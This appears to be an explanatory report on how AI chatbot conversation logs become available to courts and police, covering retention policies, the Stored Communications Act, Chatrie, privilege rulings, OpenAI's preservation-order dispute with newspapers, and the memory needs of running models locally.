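# Technical architectures that make AI conversation logs unavailable to subpoena

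## How AI conversations become records that courts and police can demand

An AI chatbot usually runs on a company's computers. That company (the provider) receives the user's prompts in readable form and keeps a copy after the chatbot answers. Courts, police and opposing litigants can demand that copy, as they have long demanded emails and search histories. Compelled disclosure is the legal term for handing over data because a subpoena, discovery order, court order or warrant requires it.

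Engineers can leave the provider with less to hand over in several ways. The provider can delete conversations soon after they end, or never write them to storage. The user can run a model on a laptop or phone. The provider can run the model inside a sealed part of a processor that its staff cannot see into, or store the chats under encryption keys that only the user holds. These designs leave the law unchanged but reduce what exists in readable form when a valid demand arrives. They also reduce how much the provider can see of people who use its model to plan violence or produce abuse material, and much of the argument over these designs is about that effect.

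Public evidence of chat logs in court is recent and limited. *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a Washington Post review of court records found chatbot conversations in 12 public cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much of what investigators and litigants collect never becomes public. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University notes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the previous six months. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, over four times the figure for the same period a year earlier. These numbers are very small for ChatGPT, which roughly one person in ten uses every week. Pfefferkorn expects them to rise,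 as requests to Google did once investigators learned what data it kept.

### Where the copies are

When a user types a question into a chatbot app, the first copy is on the device. The app may keep the conversation in local storage, the browser records the visit, and the phone's backup may copy both to a cloud account. Police who have the phone often don't need to approach the AI company, but the device can also lead them to it. In a stalking case that Pfefferkorn described in a Stanford lecture, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* (2026), FBI agents found searches for the chatbot Grok in the browser history of a suspect's seized Chromebook. They served a warrant on Grok's developer, xAI, which returned the suspect's prompts.

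The app encrypts the prompt before sending it over the internet, but an ordinary service decrypts it on the provider's servers because the model computes on plaintext (readable data). Encryption in transit therefore protects the prompt from an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network, but not from the provider. On its way to the model, the prompt passes through machines that balance traffic, check the account and count usage, and these commonly write logs. Some logs hold only metadata, which is data about the conversation other than its content, such as the account, time, network address and message size. Others include the prompt itself, for instance when engineers need to trace an error.

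The next step is inference, in which the trained model runs on the prompt to produce a response. Most consumer services save both prompt and response as chat history, so that the user can scroll back and the model can process earlier turns again. A memory feature creates another record by extracting facts about the user ("has a custody hearing in May") and feeding them into later conversations. Deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete the extracted fact. Pfefferkorn pointed out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that greater memory makes a model more useful to the user and also makes the log of that person's life more complete.

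Providers also copy conversations for abuse monitoring, in which they use classifiers, human review and account histories to find and stop harmful use. At OpenAI, software flags conversations that may involve dangerous behavior, staff can read them, and the company may go to the police if reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." A provider that can read conversations can therefore give them to police voluntarily, as well as in response to a legal demand. In a Palm Beach County, Florida, case reported by TechSpot, OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and arrested the user, who pleaded guilty. The investigation began with OpenAI's report, before any officer had asked the company for records.

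Companies do not always report flagged conversations to the police. OpenAI's systems flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before its owner committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to a lawsuit covered in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without alerting the police. The shooter opened a second account, which the company says it did not know about until after the attack, and those conversations are now evidence against OpenAI.

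Human review can also spread copies beyond the provider. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has yet found this to be true, but if it is, each of those companies could also receive a subpoena.

Users think least about the remaining copies, which are in backups and with connected services. Providers back up their databases, and a deleted chat can stay in a backup until the backup expires. When a chatbot searches the web, reads a calendar or drafts an email for the user, the search company or mail host receives part of the conversation as a query or document and keeps its own records under its own policies.

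### Who can demand them, and how

What a person can obtain depends on who is asking, whom they ask, and whether they want content or metadata.

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can make the other produce relevant documents, a process called discovery. An AI provider that is a party to the case must search its own systems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement used discovery to obtain an order for 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. The users who wrote the prompts were not parties to the case, and OpenAI objected on the grounds of their privacy but lost. District Judge Sidney Stein distinguished them from people whose phones the government had tapped because they had "voluntarily submitted their communications," as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker.

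A litigant who wants chats held by a provider that is not a party to the case needs a subpoena, which a lawyer can generally issue without first getting a judge's approval. But the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 US statute, limits when communications and storage providers may or must disclose users' content. A provider that falls under the Act "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of a communication unless a listed exception applies, and a civil subpoena is not on the list. Didwania (2023), in *A Response to Professor Wexler*, argued that the same words also block criminal defendants who subpoena a platform for evidence that might clear them. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler had argued the opposite in the Harvard Law Review. When Didwania wrote, litigants who challenged this restriction had failed.

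It is simpler to request chat logs from the user than from the provider. A party to a lawsuit has to produce relevant documents within their control, including any chat history they can open and export. When a teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, the defense lawyers obtained the teenager's ChatGPT history. In one exchange, R.K.C. had asked the chatbot what a parent meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The plaintiff's law firm said the messages did not affect the outcome. A design that hides logs only from the provider would not have kept them from the defense.

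The legal process police must use depends on the data they want, as Pfefferkorn explained in the lecture. A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber information such as a name, an IP address or a login history. To get the content of stored communications, police need a warrant, which requires them to show a judge probable cause and describe what they are looking for. A foreign government seeking content normally has to go through the US Justice Department and an American judge, but Britain and Australia have agreements that let them serve demands on American companies directly.

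Two other kinds of court order apply going forward. A preservation order requires its recipient to keep data that they would otherwise delete. It doesn't give anyone else the data, but it suspends a deletion policy that users may have relied on. This happened for some months after May 2025, when the judge in the copyright case told OpenAI to retain output logs that it would have discarded (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) gives the history). An interception order covers communications as people send them. Federal investigators need a wiretap order from a district judge, which requires a stricter showing than an ordinary warrant, so lawyers sometimes call it a superwarrant. Interception works only if there is a point where somebody can read the traffic. Whether a government can force a provider to build one is a separate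 and harder question.

### The warrant that started from two prompts

In the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, which the journalist Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes in October 2025, investigators sought the name of the user behind conversations they already had. They usually name an account and ask for its contents.

An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was talking with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and some of the answers. The agent included two of those prompts and about five pages of ChatGPT's responses in a sworn affidavit, and asked a court to make OpenAI identify whoever had typed the prompts and hand over that person's other conversations, name, address and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet whose contents are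 not public.

Pfefferkorn judged this warrant properly drawn. The prompts were distinctive and the responses long, so a match with the wrong account was very unlikely, and the affidavit linked the person who entered the prompts to the sites. But the capability troubled her, because if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered some other prompt, including one about an abortion or a protest. Courts have already approved comparable "reverse" warrants requiring Google to identify everyone who searched for a phrase or was in a particular place. OpenAI asks in its policy that a demand unambiguously identify the account, but nobody outside the company knows how it would apply that rule to a prompt that matches hundreds of users.

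### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot

Much of the scheme above assumes that the SCA applies to AI providers. Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computer storage, and chatbots do not fit neatly into its categories. The two kinds of business it covers are electronic communication services, which let users send and receive communications, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing.

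Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, former federal prosecutors (Salgado also ran law-enforcement response at Google), argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) that Congress defined "communication" broadly enough to include information that isn't sent to another person. On their reading, the term covers both data uploaded for processing and prompts typed by a user. Pfefferkorn notes that for more than twenty years courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website's server as an electronic communication, although no human sits at the server, and have counted search queries and text typed into web forms as content. She argues that prompts should be treated the same way, and that the chatbot's replies also qualify because the Act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. She concludes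 that AI companies belong to at least one of the Act's two categories and perhaps both.

She also looked for the government's view. The affidavit in the OpenAI case cites the SCA's provisions on compelled disclosure, which suggests that the agent thought the Act applied. But the citations cover both categories and don't indicate which one applies, and she concedes that the agent, who worked in a Maine field office, may have just pasted in the template used for email.

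The argument that the Stored Communications Act covers AI chats seems weaker on how providers use the data than on whether chats count as "communications". For remote computing services, the Act protects content only if the provider holds it solely to supply storage or processing and has no authority to read it for other purposes. Many AI companies reserve the right to train on chats. In July 2024 a California appeal court applied similar reasoning to social media platforms, holding that the Act did not shield users' content from a subpoena because the companies could look at it for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, criticized the decision for upsetting decades of settled understanding, and the state's supreme court agreed to review it. If applied to chatbots, the appeal court's reasoning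 would expose conversations to subpoena at the providers that make most use of them.

Even where the Act applies, Pell and Salgado note that under some readings police can get content without a warrant once it is more than 180 days old or the user has opened it. A federal appeals court closed most of that gap in practice in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), holding that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email whatever the statute permits. The ruling binds only the courts of one circuit, but large providers adopted it as policy. OpenAI discloses content to law enforcement only on a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's looser policy lists a subpoena among the forms of legal process the company may accept.

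A U.S. court has now addressed, in passing, whether the Stored Communications Act (SCA) applies to ChatGPT. Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, and the defendants asked to keep the shooter's chat logs under seal. On December 3, 2026, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, except for narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, and ordered the logs released on December 8. OpenAI had cited the SCA as one reason for secrecy, but Corley found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

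The decision is far from a ruling that the SCA does not cover chatbots. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, the logs were already in the case, and the dispute was about public access rather than forcing a provider to disclose. No other court has to follow the decision. But it weakens the assumption that the Act covers chatbots, because a provider invoked the Act in a prominent case and did not persuade the judge that it applied. If later courts exclude chatbots, the Act's bar on civil subpoenas to providers would no longer protect chatbot logs, and users would have only the Constitution to protect them from police demands.

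### What *Chatrie* decided

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but for decades the government relied on the third-party doctrine to justify taking records from companies. Under that doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialed telephone numbers, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. By that logic, a prompt sent to OpenAI is OpenAI's business record.

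The Court narrowed the doctrine on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 meters around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymized records, then more detail on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. The justices held, six to three, that acquiring this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion built on *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 decision protecting records of which cell towers a phone had used. She reasoned that Google's records were more precise than those and belonged more to the user, who could consult them as a kind of journal. She compared them to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars" that people regard as their own even on a company's servers.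 It did not matter that Chatrie had switched on the location feature, she wrote, because people do not share information in any ordinary sense just by using their phones as everyone does.

Privacy lawyers quickly applied Fourth Amendment cases to chatbots. Best Lawyers published the argument that a prompt is content in exactly the sense of *Warshak*, because a person wrote it and entrusted it to a provider, and that *Chatrie* rules out the objection that the user shared it with the company. Speakers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* likewise said that chatbots are now as much a part of modern life as the phones in *Carpenter*.

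That prediction is sensible, but it is not yet law. The Court's holding concerns location. The sentence about emails and documents is dicta, meaning the outcome did not depend on it, as even the ACLU of Massachusetts acknowledged while welcoming it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning might reach a person's Google search history, and maintained that such records still fall within the third-party doctrine. The nearest precedent supports his view. Fallon, a litigator at Robinson+Cole, pointed out that in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Lower courts also have a record of reading such decisions narrowly, as many did after *Carpenter*. Pfefferkorn, writing before the *Chatrie* ruling, expected years of litigation over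 how it would apply to AI.

On balance, the inference looks sound for full conversations. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) suggests that material is more likely to be protected when users treat it as their own and when it reveals a lot about them, and long chats about health or marriage fit both descriptions. But the protection would be limited. The Fourth Amendment restrains only governments, so it would not stop a spouse's divorce lawyer or a company defending a lawsuit from seeking the logs. Where it does apply, it normally requires police to get a warrant, which they can do if they have good evidence. In *Chatrie*, the justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the court of appeals.

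### Privilege is a narrow exception

Some users assume that a conversation about their legal troubles is off limits. Two federal rulings of February 2026 gave different answers.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant facing fraud charges in New York used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out possible defenses and later gave the results to the defense lawyers. FBI agents found the documents on seized devices. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because no lawyer had directed the research.

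In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about using ChatGPT to prepare the case, treating it as protected preparation for litigation. Litigants lose that protection if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person, so using it did not count as disclosing the material to someone.

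The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they rest mainly on different protections and because the Michigan plaintiff was doing a lawyer's job. *Heppner* matters more for system design because one of Rakoff's grounds was the provider's freedom to see and share the chats. Providers themselves rely on such terms. In a privacy suit covered by MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which prompts may go to third parties. A service whose operator could not read the chats would remove Rakoff's ground, but the chatbot would still not be a lawyer.

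### Four questions for any design

After Google began complying with geofence warrants, the kind at issue in *Chatrie*, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. While the law on these warrants was still unsettled, Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn asked what equivalent change would leave OpenAI unable to answer a warrant based on a prompt.

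A subpoena or warrant cannot obtain past conversations if no record of them exists in the visible chat history, error logs, extracted memories or backups.

A provider that holds only ciphertext, the encrypted form of conversations, can comply fully with an order without revealing their content. Metadata may remain readable, and a subpoena is enough to obtain it.

Copies of a conversation may also be on the user's phone or held by an outside reviewer, a connected mail service or the other party to a shared chat. Courts and police can demand each copy separately.

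Deletion and encryption protect past conversations, but someone might still try to force the provider to record future ones. How well those are protected depends on whether the provider can turn logging back on or send altered software to a single user, and on whether anyone outside the company would notice.

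## Keeping no logs: short retention and zero retention

Deleting chats is the easiest way to keep them from being subpoenaed, and most chatbot companies offer some version of it. Consumers get a delete button and usually a temporary chat mode. Some business customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering. All of these options depend on what the provider does, and a court can change that. In 2025, a US court order requiring OpenAI to stop deleting chats was in effect for 136 days.

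### After the user presses delete

OpenAI (2025) said in a June court filing that ChatGPT users can delete a saved conversation, close their account, or use a Temporary Chat, which disappears from the screen when closed. In each case, OpenAI commits to deleting the text from its systems within 30 days. A warrant served three weeks after a chat disappears from the user's screen may therefore still reach it.

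A chat is fairly easy to find during that month. In a July 2026 motion, the newspapers suing OpenAI say the company keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables" and then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a May 2026 hearing, OpenAI said it keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back."

Compressed logs still exist in offline storage. Vincent Monaco, the OpenAI employee who gave most of the company's evidence about its logs, told the court that they would have to be retrieved, decompressed and cleaned before use. Removing personal details from 20 million of them would alone take three to four weeks. This work supports an objection about burden, but the court in the newspapers' case made OpenAI do it anyway.

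Backups further delay deletion, unless the provider encrypts each user's data under a separate key. Destroying that key makes every copy of that user's data unreadable at once.

Research copies can outlast all of these. The newspapers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of personal details, to study how its models reproduce copyrighted text. The collection still existed in 2026. According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, the 30-day deletion did not apply to chats that the company had already de-identified and separated from the account, so deleting the original would presumably have left such a copy in place.

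The table lists the retention periods that three large providers published for consumer accounts in 2025. The providers revise these terms often, so some figures may have changed.

| Provider | Ordinary chat history | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires, with no fixed limit |
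| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes it; up to five years for training data if the user permits training | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for the text, seven for the classifier's scores |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes the original |

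The right-hand column matters most for police demands because conversations that trigger a safety classifier are more likely than most to interest an investigator, and they are also the ones the provider may keep for years.

### Zero data retention

Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send prompts and receive responses. In 2025, OpenAI normally deleted API logs after 30 days and offered zero data retention on request.

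Under zero retention, the provider's server decrypts the prompt into working memory, runs the model, returns the response and lets other data overwrite the memory. The provider doesn't write the text to disk, but it still records who made the request and how much text the model processed, for billing. Zero retention generally doesn't cover features that need stored text, such as uploaded files or saved conversation threads.

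Providers keep logs for the standard 30 days mainly to monitor abuse. Forty questions about a toxic chemical from one account in a week may suggest misuse where a single question would not, and a reviewer needs the earlier text to see the pattern. Providers also want logs to check when an outsider later reports misuse. With zero data retention, software can still screen each prompt as it arrives, but nobody can review it afterward. Providers therefore offer zero retention only to businesses that apply and are approved. These customers have signed a contract, and the provider can expect them to police their own users. People with personal accounts can't get it, even on a paid plan.

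Zero data retention often leaves the record with the customer instead of the AI provider. OpenAI told the court that API customers generally control how long their own records are kept. A legal research company might send questions to OpenAI under zero data retention but keep them in its own database, where a litigant could subpoena them. OpenAI takes a similar position on ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large employers. It says it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of those logs, which is the legal test for what a party must produce in discovery. On that view, a litigant would have to request the logs from the employer.

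A 30-day deletion policy is much easier to reverse than a system that never writes to storage. Under the policy, the text is already on disk and a scheduled job deletes it, so an engineer only has to stop the job to keep everything. If the system writes nothing, someone must first build or switch on logging, and earlier conversations can't be recovered. In both cases the customer has to trust the provider, because outsiders can't see whether a server saved a prompt. A crash report or debugging log can also save one by accident. Ordinary zero data retention comes with a contract and perhaps an auditor's report, while some newer cloud services use hardware to let outsiders check that the server has no way to keep a chat.

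Deletion therefore guarantees nothing against the provider, which reads each prompt as it arrives and can change its practice at any time. It keeps records from the state only if they are already gone. Under the Stored Communications Act, American investigators can, without a judge's approval, require a provider to preserve the records it already holds for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant. It is still unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots, but if it does, police who act quickly can have a month of supposedly temporary chats preserved.

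### When deletion becomes destruction of evidence

American companies may generally delete records on a routine schedule, and no general rule requires a chatbot provider to keep conversations in case somebody wants them later. But a party must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence is relevant to existing or future litigation, which means suspending any routine deletion of it. Lawyers call this suspension a litigation hold.

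Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for litigation, because it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and other discovery cannot restore or replace what is missing. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice," such as barring the party from using related evidence. The judge may presume that the lost material was unfavorable, instruct the jury to do the same, or decide the case against the party only if the party is found to have intended to deprive its opponent of the information. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, the opponent only has to show that such intent is more likely than not.

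Parties can dispute what counts as "reasonable steps." The official notes to the rule name proportionality as a factor, so a party can argue that keeping everything would cost far more than the evidence is worth. OpenAI has relied heavily on that argument.

The duty to preserve evidence generally binds the parties to a dispute. In a divorce, the spouses have to save their chatbot conversations, but the provider, which isn't a party, doesn't have to until someone serves it with legal process. A spouse who expects a divorce and switches to temporary chats to ask about hiding assets may face sanctions for the missing conversations, even though the provider only followed its published policy.

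### The preservation order of May 2025

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, and other news organizations followed. They claim in part that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, which makes the chat logs evidence. In January 2024, the Times sent OpenAI a letter reminding it of its duty to preserve the model's output. OpenAI replied the next month that keeping all ChatGPT conversations indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible, and it continued deleting conversations. By OpenAI's account, the Times then waited ten months before objecting.

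In January 2025 the newspapers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats of users who had requested deletion. In May the newspapers wrote to her again, accusing OpenAI of destroying large batches of data. The next day, May 13, Wang (2025) directed the company in *Order* to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until she decided otherwise. OpenAI called the accusation false and complained that it had had no chance to answer it.

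Wang worried that the surviving logs might understate the copying, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than others to delete their chats. OpenAI answered that the newspapers had no evidence for this theory. It already kept tens of billions of conversations that they could sample, and it said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the extra data would be irrelevant to their claims. Wang declined to lift the order. According to Duane Morris's summary, her position was that it was too early to weigh proportionality without more information. She asked for a way to compare the chats marked for deletion with the rest, and the parties ran a sampling exercise whose results are not public.

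Wang later clarified that the order covered the API and consumer ChatGPT, on both free and paid personal plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It had no practical effect on API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs that it "would otherwise" have deleted. The order mainly took the benefit of deletion away from people who lacked the bargaining power to negotiate a contract.

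The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to in October, ended the continuing duty as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this archive would no longer include data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

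OpenAI says that a small, audited legal and security team controls the remaining archive and may use it only to meet legal obligations. Complying with a search warrant is a legal obligation, so that restriction does not seem to prevent police from obtaining the archived data.

### What the order does to one user's chats

Suppose a user has ten temporary chats a day and the provider deletes each after 30 days. Once the user has been doing this for a month, about 300 chats exist at any time, because ten old ones go each day as ten new ones arrive. If a court suspends deletion, ten still arrive each day but none leave. After *t* days the provider holds

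300 + 10*t*

chats. That makes 600 after a month. The order against OpenAI ran for 136 days, which would bring the total to 1,660.

When the order ends, the 1,360 chats that would have been deleted during those 136 days stay in the archive, while another 300 or so keep turning over as before. The oldest archived chats date from mid-April, a month before the order, because they were still within their 30-day retention period when it began. This fits OpenAI's statement that the data it still holds runs from April to September 2025.

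A shorter retention period limits what an investigator finds on the first day of the order, but makes almost no difference to what accumulates afterward. With deletion after three days, the same user would start with 30 stored chats instead of 300, but would still have 1,390 on the day the order ended. A system that stores no chats would have none throughout the order, unless a court went further and ordered the provider to start recording.

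### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read the chats OpenAI had kept. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. By July 2025 the newspapers were asking for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. The newspapers accepted the sample but reserved the right to ask for more.

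OpenAI then changed its position and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. If the 99.994 percent figure held for the sample too, it would have handed over at most about 1,200 chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and she later refused to reconsider. In a December appeal to District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate.

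Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The sample was a small part of what OpenAI held, the company had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the newspapers could do with the material. Stein added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. OpenAI says it complied and that its access controls stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. Wang and the Times had pointed to Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in other litigation, but OpenAI said this set no precedent.

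De-identification caused its own dispute. OpenAI had delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand in each affected log, and called the data "unusable." OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on January 22, a week before the period for gathering evidence closed. The episode suggests that de-identification can't fully satisfy both sides. A long conversation about someone's illness or job may identify them even without a name, but a tool that redacts enough to prevent that also removes what the litigants need to read.

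### The demands that followed

By January 2026 the newspapers were also pursuing chats that OpenAI had deleted. *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026) reported the dispute over whether the company had kept its logs properly. The plaintiffs asked whether OpenAI could recover its "mass deletions," according to Ars Technica, and wanted Microsoft to produce its Copilot assistant's logs. OpenAI replied that nobody can restore the deleted chats. If that is right, deletion has protected those users against determined, well-funded opponents and a judge willing to order disclosure.

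The research copies were less safe from discovery. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) notes that the logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking the reproduction of protected text. The total matches the 78 million conversations from the copyright project plus a second set of 10 million that the newspapers describe. Wang postponed a decision on sanctions.

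The newspapers filed a fuller sanctions motion on July 9. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with virtually all of its API logs, and that it compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, including some already chosen for the 20 million sample. OpenAI replaced more than a million of those, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The newspapers put the share of deleted or replaced chats at 10 percent, although the two figures add up to somewhat less than that.

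In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no existing means of preserving only the conversations that mentioned the plaintiffs' content. In their motion, the newspapers now say that OpenAI had such tools all along, built for the copyright project, and had used them on tens of millions of chats. This is the motion's most important claim for users' privacy because, if it is true, OpenAI could have searched each month's logs, saved the few relevant ones and deleted the rest on schedule. OpenAI's position during discovery was that those tools addressed a different question from the one the plaintiffs were asking.

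The newspapers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample and to treat as established that the logs contain substantial copying of their work. They also want the jury to be told that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. They are asking for legal fees as well; the Times had already spent more than $28 million on its campaign against AI companies, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

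OpenAI responded in mid-August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case," as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of mischaracterizing events and objecting to routine practices. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

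The newspapers' case looks weaker for the period before the order. OpenAI had disclosed its deletion policy in February 2024, and Wang declined to suspend it in January 2025, so it is hard to infer an intent to hide evidence. Deletion after May 13 is more difficult to defend. OpenAI told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving the text of consumer and API conversations. The newspapers say Monaco's later testimony shows that the company took no steps to comply, but the public version of their motion redacts that testimony. Wang has not resolved the conflict. In February 2026 she said there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied with her order, "given how explicit it was."

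## Running the model on the user's own device

A company that never receives a conversation has no log of it to delete or to keep under a preservation order. Users can arrange this themselves by running, on their own device, an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The user first installs a program called a runner, such as Ollama or LM Studio, and chooses a model from a public library. The runner downloads a large file of parameters, the numbers that training produced. When the user types a prompt, the runner splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs the model on the computer's own processor and prints the reply token by token. After the download, this works without an internet connection. The library's operator may know which network address downloaded which model, but neither the operator nor the model's developer receives the prompts.

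### How much memory a model needs

The main obstacle is memory. To answer at a usable speed, the computer has to hold all the parameters, also called weights, in its working memory at once. In bytes, that takes

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. Home users mostly run compressed copies that round each parameter to about 4 bits, which loses some quality. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

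The conversation itself needs more memory. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. The runner keeps them in a cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with every word that the user or the model adds. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

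The 2 is there because the runner stores both keys and values, and the heads are parallel units within a layer.

Qwen3-8B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 8.2 billion parameters and 36 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 147,456 bytes to the cache. Qwen3-4B has about half the parameters but the same cache per token. Many newer models use designs that shrink the cache, but the calculation is similar.

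| Model | Length of conversation | Weights at 4 bits | Cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32,768 tokens (about 25,000 words) | 4.1 GB | 4.8 GB | 8.9 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) | 4.1 GB | 0.6 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) | 2.0 GB | 0.6 GB | 2.6 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run Qwen3-8B through the long conversation with room left for the operating system. On a phone with 8 GB, the same model would leave almost no memory for anything else, even in a short conversation, so Qwen3-4B is more realistic. Real files are somewhat larger than the sizes in the table because compressed formats also store numbers for undoing the rounding.

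Memory limits speed too. The processor must read essentially all the weights to produce each token, so a laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB per second can't produce more than about 24 tokens a second with Qwen3-8B. The 2026 shortage of memory chips raises the price of the component that local models need most, and adds most to the cost of machines that can hold larger, better models.

### How far local models trail the cloud

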